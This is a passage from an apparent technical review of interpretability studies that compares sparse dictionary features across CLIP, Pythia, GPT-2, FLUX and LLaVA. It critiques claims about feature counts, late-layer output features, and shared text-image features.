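| 9 | 965 | +0.6 | 67.6 | +81.5 |
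| 10 | 855 | +0.3 | 49.1 | +51.4 |
| 11 | 1,142 | +3.6 | 31.6 | +54.1 |
| 12 | 829 | +0.5 | 11.0 | +3.9 |

The researchers conclude that both models use more concepts when the input makes less sense, especially in their middle layers. They link this to the low overlap between dictionaries trained on noise in CLIP's middle layers, and suggest that the models impose structure that the input lacks.

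The two results are less alike than this summary implies. CLIP's count rose by only 4% at its peak, while Pythia's more than doubled. CLIP's increase was concentrated in layer 6 and almost vanished in layer 7, whereas Pythia's was large from layer 7 to layer 11. Pythia's largest proportional increase was at layer 11, where the count rose 2.7-fold, and that layer is near the output rather than in the middle of the network.

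The CLIP dictionaries were also trained with penalties and learning rates that varied by layer, so the jump at layer 6 may partly reflect those settings. Pythia's dictionaries had the same settings in layers 1 to 11, which makes its pattern more reliable.

The shuffled squares also don't line up with CLIP's 32-pixel patches. With 28-pixel squares, a vertical and a horizontal cut pass through every one of the 49 patches. With 56-pixel squares the cuts affect 33 patches, and with 112-pixel squares only 13. At layer 6, the count rose by 38, 21 and 8 features respectively, roughly in step with the number of cut patches. The extra features might therefore respond to artificial edges inside patches rather than to the jumbled arrangement. Shuffling whole 32-pixel patches would test the arrangement alone. The text experiment is closer to that test because it keeps each word whole.

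A higher count may also reflect the dictionary more than the model. A dictionary trained on ordinary photographs may need extra features to reconstruct an unfamiliar vector, even if CLIP isn't using more concepts. Comparing how accurately the dictionaries reconstruct normal and shuffled inputs would help separate these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that the count reflects how well CLIP handles an image. Suresh and colleagues used the layer 6 count alone to predict whether CLIP would misclassify a natural photograph. The prediction scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But unusual photographs are probably harder both for CLIP to classify and for a dictionary to rebuild, so this modest link fits either explanation.

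### Whether vision has an output stage

A language model has to predict the next token from each token's final vector, which gives its last layers a clear job, and Pythia's dictionaries show signs of this. The number of active features per token fell from 68 at layer 9 to 11 at layer 12, even though the last layer had a weaker sparsity penalty, which would normally raise the count. Only 22% of the last dictionary's features ever fired, compared with 94% in the layer before. But features can also fail to fire because training went badly, so these drops don't prove that there is an output stage.

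An experiment on Gemma 2B, another language model, suggests that late layers keep less of the general information about a text. Suresh and colleagues asked the model to summarize 1,006 articles and scored each summary for made-up content. They then tried to predict the scores from the features active on the original articles. Features in layer 11 explained about 27% of the variation, while those in layer 18, the last, predicted the scores no better than chance.

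An output stage is harder to define in vision. An image classifier ends in a list of classes, and its late features often match those classes. But a "freight car" feature could represent either the object in the photograph or the class the model is about to output. The two are nearly always the same in ordinary image classification, unlike in the Dallas example, where the answer, "Austin", does not appear in the prompt.

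One could test whether late features represent the output or the image by training two classifiers on the same animal photographs, one to name the species and the other the habitat. Late features that changed with the labels would be closer to output features, while those present in both models would more likely represent the image itself. Dorszewski and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments can't distinguish the two because they changed the images as well as the labels.

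CLIP produces one vector, which researchers compare with captions or words they choose, so it has no fixed list of answers. Some late features nevertheless behave much like the "say Austin" features. When Joseph and colleagues strengthened one feature, nearly all the probability moved to the word "dragon". Strengthening another spread the probability across helicopter-related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

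The resemblance depends partly on the researchers' list of 5,000 words. If the list had left out "dragon", the same feature would have pushed CLIP towards a different word. Another feature pushed CLIP towards "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", with no single word standing out, and Joseph and colleagues suspect that the list lacks a word for what that feature represents.

Any shift to output features at the end of CLIP should also occur mainly in the class token. In a typical language model, every token's prediction contributes to the training loss. In CLIP, only the class token's final output does, so what the last layer writes to the patch tokens has no effect on the loss.

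### How many features are active at once

Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features on CLIP's patch tokens, compared with an average of 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2. These ranges allow ratios from 6 (300/50) to 35 (700/20), which does not match their description of CLIP's count as 3 to 14 times higher.

They also say that language models keep fairly consistent sparsity across layers, but Pythia's count of active features varies about sixfold, from 11 to 68. The count also depends on the tool, since Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per token for their cross-layer transcoders.

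A larger problem is that the two sets of dictionaries came from different projects. The GPT-2 figures come from publicly released dictionaries, while Joseph and colleagues trained their own for CLIP, with 49,152 features and a wide range of sparsity penalties. For the output of CLIP's first MLP, making the penalty ten times weaker raised the number of active features from 57 to 598, but raised the share of the signal that the dictionary explained only from 89% to 99%.

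Dictionaries for the same layer of the same model can differ widely in how many features they use. For the eleventh of CLIP's 12 layers, *Prisma*, by Joseph and colleagues, lists a dictionary that uses 89 features per patch and explains 72% of the variance. Suresh and colleagues used one that has 1,142 active features and explains 99%. The counts differ by a factor of 13, almost as much as the largest gap claimed between vision and language.

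A fairer comparison would hold accuracy constant. Pythia is useful here because it has the same number of layers as CLIP's Base model and the same vector length, 768. These dictionaries come closest to matching at the eleventh layer:

| Model | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, patch tokens | 89 | 72% | 49,152 |
| Pythia-160m | 32 | 70% | 24,576 |

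CLIP still uses more features per token than Pythia, but the ratio is about 2.8. Joseph and colleagues' TopK dictionaries explained 68% to 83% of the variance in CLIP's layers with 64 features per token, while Pythia's L1 dictionaries explained 70% to 92% with 11 to 68. This comparison probably understates how many more features CLIP needs, because TopK dictionaries usually need fewer active features than L1 dictionaries for the same accuracy.

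Dictionaries that reconstruct activations equally well may still differ in the quality of their features. In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues report that their TopK dictionaries still contained polysemantic features at 64 and 128 active features per token, so CLIP may need more than 128. Explained variance can also mislead in vision, because a few outlier tokens with very large norms can account for much of the total variance. A dictionary that reconstructs those tokens well could score well while missing detail in ordinary patches.

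*Prisma* (Joseph et al.) suggests three possible reasons for any real gap that remains: images may contain more information per token, patch tokens and the class token may need different levels of sparsity, and training methods developed for language may suit vision poorly. It also notes that CLIP divides an image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 can read 1,024 at once. At 500 features per token, an image uses about 25,000 feature activations. A full GPT-2 input uses about 12,000 to 76,000, based on the paper's range of 12 to 74 per token.

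The totals are similar, but there is no obvious reason to treat one photograph as equal to 1,024 tokens of text. Comparing patch sizes is a better test. If token size explains the gap, smaller patches should need fewer features each. Lim and colleagues' dictionaries for 16-pixel patches averaged 149 to 299 active features, compared with 300 to 700 for 32-pixel patches. That fits the explanation, but the dictionaries also had different training settings.

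### Text and images in one model

CLIP differs from GPT-2 and Pythia in architecture, data and training task. Comparing text and images within a single model that processes both removes some of these differences. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates an image from a written prompt by removing noise in four steps. In its first 19 blocks, text and image tokens pass through separate weights and exchange information only through attention.

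The researchers trained a transcoder with 49,152 features for each stream and compared three blocks, numbered from 0:

| Block | Text features | Image features |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Phrases such as "crochet teddy bear" and "taking a photograph" | Vertical edges; red areas; grids |
| 12 | People's names; quantities such as "four photos" | Bicycles; cat eyes; hands gripping objects; reflections and shadows |
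| 18 | Mostly the marker for the end of the text; some on the first word | Floors and tabletops; the right-hand outline of objects; city scenes |

Early features in the text stream represent phrases, while those in the image stream represent edges and colours. Both streams have more abstract features in the middle blocks. By block 18, most of the inspected text features no longer respond to the content of the prompt, while the image features represent layout and setting.

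Mazur and colleagues suggest that the text stream has passed its content to the image stream by this point. Their other experiments show a similar transfer over the four denoising steps. Text sources accounted for about 90% of the influence on the traced image features in the first step, but only 5% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, whereas suppressing them in the last two never did. These results make the explanation plausible, but they don't establish that the transfer also happens from block to block.

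The block comparison has other limits. The text tokens come from T5, a separate language model that has already processed the prompt, so block 6 is not an early stage of language processing. Block 18 isn't very late either, because 38 more blocks follow in which text and images share weights. The researchers also displayed only 256 features from each transcoder and chose them with a score that favours strong, fairly frequent activations.

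Unlike ordinary language models, the text stream in FLUX is not trained to predict the next word, and the late text features described in the study are not tied to producing one. We would expect this if "say Austin" features come from the next-token objective rather than from processing text in general.

In FLUX, simple visual features can also depend on complex ones. An image feature in block 10 for red areas takes most of its input from the text stream, including features for the word "red", for related colours and for red objects such as tomatoes. This helps explain why the model often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one.

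To test this, the researchers generated 30 images for each of three prompts that asked for unusual colours. Suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested colour in a minority of images. When they also suppressed three text features associated with red objects, 26 to 30 of the 30 images had the right colour. In FLUX, the concept of a stop sign helps to make the image red, whereas an image classifier uses red to help recognize a stop sign. The order from simple to complex may therefore depend on whether a model is recognizing images or generating them.

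LLaVA 1.5 feeds images into a language model. An image encoder turns the picture into patch tokens, and a small network called the projector converts these into vectors that the language model processes alongside words. Olson and colleagues trained one dictionary on the projector's output and another on layer 6 of the language model. In several images, features were active in the same main regions at both points, and in additional patches at layer 6.

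They take this as a sign that visual information persists through the early language layers instead of immediately becoming abstract language. They call the finding preliminary, and it is based on inspecting examples. Some persistence is expected in a residual stream, and because the two dictionaries are separate, activity in the same region doesn't show that the same features survived. If the finding holds, image tokens skip the word-by-word first stage of a language model, since they arrive already processed and match no entry in its vocabulary.

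Olson and colleagues also looked for features that LLaVA uses for both text and images in its middle layers. They asked the model to define a concept ("What is a clock?"), then to describe a picture from the same class, using a prompt that didn't name the class. For nearly every class they examined, the most active features in the two tasks overlapped.

The researchers took the image features from LLaVA's written response, so both sets of features may come from English sentences about clocks. This makes the result weaker evidence for shared visual and verbal features than it seems. A better test would take features from the image tokens and check whether a picture of a clock shares more features with the definition of a clock than with that of a teapot.
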